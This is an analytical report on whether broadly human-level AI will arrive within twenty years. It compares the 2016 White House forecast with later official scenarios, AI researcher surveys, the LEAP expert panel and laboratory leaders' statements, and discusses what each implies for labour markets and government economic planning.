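# Whether broadly human-level AI will arrive within twenty years, and what the forecasts mean for economic planning

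## The official forecast of 2016 and official assessments since

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for work that ordinarily takes human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. For most of the field's history, each program could do only one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. Broadly human-level AI would match people across the full range of cognitive work. Governments have a practical reason to ask when it might arrive, because training programmes, unemployment insurance, income taxes and budget projections all depend on assumptions about how much work will still need people in ten or twenty years. But knowing when the capability will exist would settle less about how fast the economy will change than people tend to think.

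On 12 October 2016, in the letter that opens the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), President Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would reach broadly applicable, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years. A companion report on jobs and growth, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. Its opening letter repeats the October sentence almost word for word but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely", without explanation. Holdren and Smith signed both letters, and the heads of the White House economic and domestic policy councils also signed the second. The 20 years end in 2036, so half of that period has passed.

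### Grounds for "very unlikely"

The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates federal science policy, defined general AI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It defined narrow AI as systems for one kind of application, such as strategy games, translation or image recognition, and saw a "broad chasm" between the two. The council judged that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow solutions had made little headway. It explained in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so no one could generalise from a single solution. The council agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

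That consensus looks weaker in the footnote that supports it. The council wrote there that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries from now, and in 2016 the year 2030 was only fourteen years away, well within the twenty-year period. Most of the footnote concerns past over-optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took forty years. This is a fair reason to distrust confident early dates, but much weaker support for a confident late one. Elsewhere in the same report, the council cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin toss.

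The numbers also pose a problem. The council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents gave human-level general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. To see what that implies for 2036, it helps to treat a forecast as a spread of probability over years. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2100, and leave the rest for later or never. The year at which the running total reaches 50% is that person's median forecast; for a group, the median is the middle answer. This forecaster's median is 2045, but the forecast still includes a 10% chance of arrival by 2030.

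If a respondent gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040, the implied chance of arrival between 2016 and 2036 depends on how the risk is spread over time. It is about 44% if the yearly chance is constant, and about a third if the yearly chance grows with the square of the time elapsed since 2016. Most people would not call either figure very unlikely. The council rightly described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but it evidently gave more weight to the private-sector experts than to the survey, the only set of numbers it quoted.

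The people who wrote in to the White House were mostly closer to its conclusion. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments in June 2016 and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from some of them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and it picked passages on that theme, so they are not a random sample. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligent machines. Smith thought successes such as the game-playing program AlphaGo had given people a false impression of general, transferable intelligence. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that broadly superhuman behaviour was decades away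 and might never come. Both were talking about machines that exceed people, a higher bar than the council's general AI. Obama, in an interview with *Wired* that MIRI also quotes, spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", if ever, and wanted benchmarks that would show general intelligence coming.

The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers about such benchmarks. Some looked for breadth, such as a robot that could do all household cleaning as well as a person. Others expected a single method to handle domains that had needed several. The technical problem that came up most often was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, would then pick up Chinese-to-French translation or Russian poetry much faster. The council recommended that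 its subcommittee on machine learning watch for these milestones and revise the list as expert opinion changed.

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, objected to the October report within seven weeks. The report had remarked that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) instead compared AI to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis, because mental behaviour tracks physical brain function in detail, and that engineers will therefore eventually build brains as good as human ones and then better. In the near term many people would lose their jobs, and eventually machines would do every job better and more cheaply. Artificial brains could also vary in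 size as much as buildings do, which would let the rich buy intelligence and use it to get richer. Hibbard complained that the White House had made weak recommendations on openness because it underestimated these effects. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

Hibbard gives no date, and the argument could be right without making the October forecast wrong, because the fact that minds are physical shows that a thinking machine is possible but not how soon one will arrive. The objection is stronger against the choice of a 20-year frame. If the eventual change is as large as Hibbard believes, even a modest chance that it comes early deserves serious attention. The council, however, had concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the sensible near-term policies were almost identical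 whether or not the worries proved justified.

### Which machine the forecast is about

Much of the apparent disagreement about when general AI will arrive comes from differing definitions. The council's definition requires a system to match a person on cognitive tasks, but not on physical ones such as folding laundry. It also sets no limit on cost, so a machine that matched an accountant at ten times the accountant's salary would qualify while changing very little in the economy.

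Other definitions are stricter. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two sound nearly equivalent, but HLMI is defined by tasks and full automation of labour by whole occupations.

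The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, rates AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine indicators, which range from language and problem solving to physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. A score of 5 is roughly human level. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that scores 5 on all nine, including robotics. The systems of late 2024 scored 3 on language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and 2 on the other five. The paper also notes that leading AI developers use "AGI" more loosely, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work.

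Forecasts for AI that can do "most" work and AI that can do "all" work can differ by years, as can forecasts for "cognitive" and "physical" work. Without contradiction, a person can expect AGI in the developers' sense in 2029, the council's general AI in 2035 and full automation of labour in 2070. The 2016 forecast is about cognitive work, and this report uses "broadly human-level AI" in that sense from here on.

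### Automation one task at a time

The December report was about the economy, and discussing it requires three terms. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists treat it as a rough measure of better technology and organisation. According to the Executive Office of the President, American labour productivity grew by 2.5% a year in the decade after 1995 but by only 1.0% a year in the decade after 2005, so its economists were, if anything, hoping for more automation. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, said the biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it.

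The 2016 forecast predicted that AI would arrive piecemeal, as a collection of technologies that firms would apply to specific tasks. For the next decade or so, its effects on work would continue those that computers had been having since the late 20th century. Computers had taken over predictable, easily programmed tasks, which hurt filing clerks, switchboard operators and travel agents, and had made people who solve problems for a living more productive. Economists call this skill-biased technical change, in which better-educated workers gain relative to less-educated ones.

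Estimates of how many jobs were at risk depended on whether researchers assessed whole occupations or the tasks within them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could take over, and used the answers to estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk over the next decade or two. Researchers at the OECD replied that machines replace tasks, and that most occupations combine tasks a machine can do with others it cannot. They counted only the jobs that might disappear entirely and arrived at 9%. The Executive Office of the President reported both estimates without choosing between them. Under both methods, people with low pay or little schooling were most at risk. By the Frey and Osborne estimates, 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying over $40.

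According to the White House economists, shrinking and closing businesses ordinarily destroy about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses add slightly more. If the 47% were spread evenly over twenty years, it would come to 0.6% of jobs a quarter, or 1.2% if spread over ten. Even the alarming estimate therefore adds between a tenth and a fifth to the usual turnover. But the comparison makes adjustment look easier than it would be, because a cook whose restaurant closes can usually cook somewhere else, whereas a driver whose occupation is vanishing has to find a different kind of work. The December report acknowledges this when it says the outcome depends on how fast the changes come and how far the losses are concentrated in occupations that are hard to leave.

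The 2016 forecast uses driving as its worked example. The Council of Economic Advisers considered 3.7 million American driving jobs and weighted each occupation by the share of jobs that automated vehicles could threaten. Heavy-truck drivers, who do little besides drive, got a weight of 0.8 to 1.0, while school-bus drivers, who also look after children, got 0.3 to 0.4. In total, the Council estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs could be threatened or substantially altered. It added that the change might take years or decades, because widespread use lags behind technical possibility.

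That lag is between capability, meaning what AI systems can do, and adoption, meaning how widely people use them in real work. A forecast about capability becomes a forecast about jobs only with a further assumption about adoption. Adoption also depends on insurance, law, cost, habit and the time it takes to replace a fleet of trucks.

The pace of disruption matters as much as its size. Almost half of American employees worked in agriculture in 1870, and fewer than 2% did by 2016. This enormous shift averaged about a third of a percentage point a year. Disruption is gradual when, as in this case, it is spread over enough years for workers, firms and institutions to adjust as it happens. Over a single decade, the same shift would have moved nearly five percentage points of the workforce every year. Governments build their budgets on a baseline projection, the central path they expect for growth,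 employment and revenue. They can account for gradual change by correcting that projection slightly each year, but a sudden shift makes it useless.

A change that is gradual for a country can still be abrupt for individual workers. Ten or more years after losing a job because a plant closed or a company moved, workers still earn at least 10% less than before, according to research cited by the Executive Office of the President. Some stop looking for work and so drop out of the unemployment rate, which counts only people who want a job and are looking for one. Their exit does lower the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, so a government watching for damage from automation has to follow both rates.

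This reasoning relies on the forecast about general AI particularly in the near-term analysis, where displaced workers can find new jobs because people keep an advantage in social intelligence, creativity, judgement, general knowledge and manual dexterity. The White House economists expected new jobs in working alongside AI, developing it, supervising it, and adapting roads and laws to it. All of that is reasonable if general AI stays out of reach for twenty years, but its arrival within that time would erode every one of those human advantages except manual dexterity.

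In a two-page box headed "The End of Work?", the 2016 report raises the possibility that AI differs from earlier technology because it replicates intelligence, and might replace much human work instead of complementing it. Society might then need some way other than wages to share out what it produces. The report calls this scenario speculative and gives no date for it. It also says that the evidence allows no specific predictions and that policymakers must prepare for a range of outcomes, from no large new effects to a larger shock in which many more workers need help. Its policy proposals are mostly about education, training and a stronger safety net. The advice in the body of the report is thus more cautious than the sentence in its opening letter, although the upper end of the range it describes is still a faster version of ordinary job loss.

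### Official assessments after 2016

Nobody in an official position seems to have been keen to name a number of years again. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence convenes a panel of researchers every few years to assess the field. The first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016, a month before the White House report. The panel focused mainly on what specialised systems would do in a typical North American city, and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The second panel, in 2021, still judged the field to be far from fully general systems. Neither panel gave a year or a probability for human-level AI.

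Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, acknowledges the difficulty of forecasting AI, noting that few people five years earlier, in 2016, would have predicted systems that generate text almost indistinguishable from human prose. The commission saw no slowdown ahead, but still described existing systems as narrow and deep, and fundamentally different from human ability. The report's survey of the technology sets out research directions for the next decade, including common-sense reasoning and more general AI, but gives no date for the arrival of human-level AI.

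Governments commissioned an international scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), concluded in January of that year that the future of general-purpose AI was "remarkably uncertain". (General-purpose AI means systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, a much lower bar than human level.) The report found experts divided, with some thinking severe risks were decades away and others expecting them within a few years. These views are about danger and bear only indirectly on human-level ability, but their range resembles the one in the council's footnote, except that the earliest dates are sooner.

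The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, progress between now and 2030 could slow or plateau, continue, or speed up, but these possible paths come with no odds and no date for human-level AI.

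In January 2026, two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed much the same question with outside specialists at a meeting in Washington (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They considered which warning signs might mark a transition to more general systems and what "no-regrets" steps the government could take beforehand. This was a think-tank event, not an official assessment, but the search for warning signs repeats the council's milestone exercise of ten years earlier.

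The OECD paper of February 2026 describes the scenarios most explicitly. Hobbs and colleagues, who drew on discussions with the writers of the international safety report, set out four paths to 2030. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. If it slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI completes many professional digital tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities and found too little evidence to rule out any of the four. Theirs is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official view.

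They also interviewed nine experts, among them Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. For 2030, the experts expected an outcome between slowing and continuing progress, and therefore short of human level. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included acceleration in that range, and others doubted that AI would match people even over decades. Nine people are too few to say much about expert opinion in general, and the paper uses information only up to October 2025.

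*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, came out four months later, in June. It updates a set of scenarios that the office wrote in 2023 and published in April 2025. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* also presented that earlier set as "not predictions". For the original set, officials picked five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded incoherent combinations until 13 remained, then had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. In a change that bears directly on economic planning, officials made labour displacement, formerly part of adoption, a separate uncertainty in the 2026 revision, so that nobody would confuse how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs.

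| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | How people use it | Growth and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Widely, but with limited access and autonomy | Minimal economic gain; losses confined to certain roles and sectors |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Significant adoption, much of it of cheap, freely available models | Modest gain; considerable displacement |
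| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks | Boom; many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Rapid adoption; people drop out of most tasks | Large productivity gains; widespread displacement |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid adoption, including in critical systems | Growth at post-war-boom levels; unemployment above recession levels |

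In the table, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI but end with different labour markets. The same is true of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The scenarios differ in adoption as well as capability, so a planner who knew for certain what AI would be able to do in 2030 would still not know whether to expect a boom with new jobs or a wave of redundancies. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable systems will find more users, but acknowledges that law, cost or public hostility could prevent this.

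The British scenarios have a higher floor than the OECD paper's. Hobbs and colleagues keep open a plateau at roughly the level of 2025, while the Government Office for Science's lowest capability score still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. One reason for the difference may be how much AI advanced between the two publications. The British authors cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In March 2024, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person some 4 minutes. By February 2026, they did so on tasks that take 12 hours. The British authors caution that these measurements cover structured, checkable work and are a poor guide to messier jobs. Even so, the OECD scenario in which AI in 2030 manages tasks of a few hours with a lot of help already looked dated for software when it was published.

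Both documents treat it as plausible that AI will surpass people at cognitive work by 2030. In Take-Off this happens from 2029, seven years before the White House window closes. Even then, the British document projects that the automation of physical labour will lag behind, and its two most disruptive scenarios describe it as increasingly likely by 2040. Officials in 2016 called the arrival of broadly human-level AI within twenty years very unlikely, whereas their successors think departments should test their plans against its arrival much sooner.

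The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. Three of the five scenarios reach or approach human-level AI by 2030, but that share is not a probability, because the scenarios were chosen to contrast with one another and a different panel might have voted for two such scenarios, or four. A finance ministry can use the set to find out which of its policies would fail, but to decide how much money to set aside for those failures it needs probabilities from surveys and forecasters.

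## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. No comparable survey has run as long, so it is the best source on how expert opinion has changed.

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and mainly asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a web page the group updated until 2024, reproduces the wording. Respondents are told to disregard tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They must also assume that science continues without disruption. Their dates are therefore estimates of when the capability will exist under fairly favourable conditions, and don't include the time firms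 take to decide whether to buy it.

Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The 2024 results in the table come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site. "Even odds" means the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead | Even odds of full automation of labour |
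|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | After 2100 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The date by which AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. Katja Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. AI Impacts, which Grace leads, later gave the 2022 result as 2060. Three surveys by other teams between 2017 and 2019 put even odds of human-level AI somewhere from 2059 to 2074, so AI Impacts was not alone in finding a late date.

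The forecast date then moved 12 years closer between mid-2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years closer by December 2024. AI Impacts had widened its mailing list from two publication venues to six in 2023, so new respondents may explain some of the 12-year shift. They don't explain the five-year shift well, because the 2024 survey used the same six venues. The 2024 survey was also the first in which the combined forecast gave HLMI better than even odds of arriving within 20 years.

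These surveys also give a rough check on the White House's forecast. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061. A straight line between those points gives about 22% by 2036, the end of the White House's 20-year period. The 2023 forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which gives about 28% by the same method. In 2016, then, researchers gave roughly a one-in-five chance of AI more capable than the kind the White House called very unlikely, though their answers were published too late for Holdren and Smith to use.

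### Full automation of labour, half a century later

The last column of the table contains the biggest puzzle in the data. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so full automation of labour ought to become possible no later than HLMI. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a forecast for full automation 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was 56 years among those who answered in 2024. Both questions are about feasibility, so the gap should not include time for firms to adopt the machines. AI Impacts also assigns the questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because more sceptics got the one about occupations.

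The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the combination close to absurd. Taken literally, it means that people build AI that can do everything better than they can, then leave it mostly unused for generations, even though the same AI could do AI research. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but suspects that differences in definition and wording are part of the reason.

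Respondents asked about "every task" may think of computer work like their own, while those asked about occupations may picture a surgeon or a plumber. One occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay full automation by decades, so 2042 would in effect be a forecast for cognitive work and 2098 a forecast for robots. Alternatively, the word "occupation" may make respondents think of licences, unions and customers, whatever the instructions say, and 2098 would then be partly a forecast of adoption. The published answers are consistent with either explanation.

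Anyone who quotes only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the full-automation answers biases the headline figure.

In some surveys, HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence", which has a different definition. An older set of polls by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rightly treats the 69-year gap as evidence that wording matters, but it attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the AI Impacts result. A reader of the review would wrongly conclude that the researchers' 2047 forecast was for machines with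 merely typical professional skill.

### How the arithmetic moves the date

The 2047 forecast combines answers to two question formats, so it is not simply the median of a list of years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half give the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years. Logically, the two formats should produce the same forecast, but people who are given fixed years tend to forecast later dates. It is easier to write a small percentage next to "in ten years" than to name a date a century away for an even chance.

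AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves (1,714 for HLMI in 2023). The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

Both steps involve judgement. In a simplified example, a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and 20% within 20, but does not say when the chance reaches 50%. If the probability keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 50% after 50 years. If the yearly chance of arrival, given that HLMI has not yet arrived, stays constant, which fits the two answers almost as well, it takes 66 years. For respondents who expect HLMI late, much of the forecast therefore depends on the statistician's choice of curve.

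How the answers are averaged matters just as much. If three researchers think human-level AI has an even chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively, the median of their answers is 20 years and the mean is 77. If each assumes the same chance of arrival every year, averaging their probability curves, as AI Impacts does, gives about 25 years. All three figures are valid, and a newspaper could report any of them as "what experts think".

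In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the 2023 answers about HLMI with those about full automation and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published headline from the same survey was an even chance by 2047. Pooling is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event, but misleading if respondents were thinking of software in one case and robots in the other.

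### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

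In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the organisers asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
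- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and a machine can meet it even if it costs more than the people it replaces. But it requires much better work than the average worker's, so a system that did accounting only as well as an ordinary accountant would not meet the definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of arrival in 2039 or earlier, 50% in 2050 or earlier and 75% in 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median arrival year of 2047.

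The experts' overall probability of AGI by a given year is their 80% probability that it arrives this century, multiplied by the probability that it arrives by that year if it does. This gives about 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50). Linear interpolation between those points gives 33% by 2046, twenty years after the survey. The corresponding figure for superforecasters is a little under 40%. The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which by interpolation is around 2057.

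Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. For example, three imaginary panellists might give 50%, 80% and 95% for AGI before 2100, and 25%, 60% and 5% respectively for arrival by 2039 if it comes at all. The product of the medians, 80% and 25%, is 20%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 12.5%, 48% and just under 5%, so the median is 12.5%. The shortcut works well if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely but is an assumption.

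LEAP's panellists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is different from forecasting AGI itself. The Institute presumably chose a vote because it gives a definite answer, while no ready test covers every desk job in the economy. But the panel could agree years after AGI arrives if panellists wait for proof in the last few occupations. It could also agree too early if an impressive system persuades them before anyone has checked what it can do.

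Similar wording had already caused an argument over the first wave, in 2025. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress came closest to what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, and critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. An answer of 25%, for example, could come from an expert who sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone agrees about it, or from one who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge it. The Institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result, in both the report and its *Introducing LEAP*, to describe the share of panellists expected to choose the scenario.

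The AGI question in wave 8 is better in this respect because panellists gave the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. That is still not quite the same as the probability that AGI will be built.

LEAP's experts give a later date than the AI Impacts researchers, around 2057 rather than 2042, even though they answered more than a year afterwards and their definition of AGI does not require physical work. Some of the difference must come from the conditions, since the AI Impacts respondents assume undisrupted science while LEAP's have to allow for wars, bans and a slow vote. Some may come from LEAP's inclusion of economists and policy researchers, who are not on the AI Impacts mailing list. The choice of format also changes the answers within a single survey, so a gap of 15 years between two surveys is not very surprising.

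The panel's views are also changing. In the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panellists also forecast METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected the time horizon for 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the wave closed.

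### Laboratory leaders and a small poll

People who run AI laboratories give far earlier dates. The Free Press Journal, in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, close to what the White House meant in 2016. Shane Legg, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The name suggests a lower bar than LEAP's. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts think even superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

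*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about. Those leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also raise money on the expectation that the models will be valuable, so it is hard to know how much to discount what they say.

Staff at one AI company seem to share their leaders' expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. This makes it less likely that early dates are only a sales pitch by company leaders. But people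 who expect AI to change everything are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many staff will have a financial stake in being right.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy over that one year does not show which group to believe.

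In the most recent poll of researchers, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the results, defines AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Only 4% thought it impossible.

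Of the same respondents, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is already here or will arrive within five years. These views are consistent if breakthroughs are coming quickly, though some respondents may not have compared their answers.

The Cybernews poll deserves limited weight. It had 103 respondents, so the 22% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points even if they were a random sample of the whole field, which is unlikely for an online poll by a news outlet. Its definition of AGI, which requires "a wide range of tasks", is also much easier to meet than LEAP's, which requires 90% of the tasks in every desk occupation. A researcher could reasonably say that AGI already exists by the Cybernews definition but is fifteen years away by LEAP's.

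### Who answers

Several of the polls that shaped opinion before 2016 took place at conferences about AGI, which people who think it impossible or very distant are unlikely to attend. According to AI Impacts, respondents at two such meetings, in 2009 and 2012, gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040. The 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published at two mainstream conferences, produced an even-odds date two decades later than that.

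Selecting people by their publications removes that bias but introduces others. Only about one researcher in ten responded in 2024, compared with one in five in 2016, so the risk of an unrepresentative sample has grown with each round. AI Impacts thinks the sample includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues on its list. If those people share the views of Anthropic's staff, a survey that fully represented them would have given earlier dates.

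Researchers' opinions can also affect whether they reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated how much this could matter. About 40% of respondents had put the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the true share would be about 20%. Similarly, if half the respondents expect HLMI within 20 years, and researchers who expect it are twice as likely to reply, then only a third of all researchers expect it.

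Christiano's example uses a large bias, and there are reasons to think the real one is smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, that respondents are paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate, but they were only around a tenth of the population, which limits the effect on the totals. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who answered expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

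LEAP has its own bias. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about events such as elections and wars that resolve within a year or so, and it isn't clear how far that skill carries over to a technology decades away. Their forecasts for AGI are slightly earlier than the experts', though. The public has gone from forecasting earlier dates than the experts to forecasting later ones. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, non-experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. In LEAP's 2026 wave, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts.

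### Where "unlikely within twenty years" still holds

Official climate assessments use "unlikely" for chances below a third and "very unlikely" for chances below a tenth. This is only a convention, but it offers a way to quantify the White House's words. Straight-line interpolation of each of the larger surveys gives a rough probability for 2046, twenty years from now.

| Survey | What has to be possible | Chance by 2046 |
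|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, answers from 2023 | Full automation of labour | About 15% |
| Adamczewski, same survey | Full automation and HLMI pooled | Just under 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI in desk work, by majority vote | About 33% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same | Just under 40% |
| Portfolio, AI Impacts answers from 2024 | HLMI | Over 50% |

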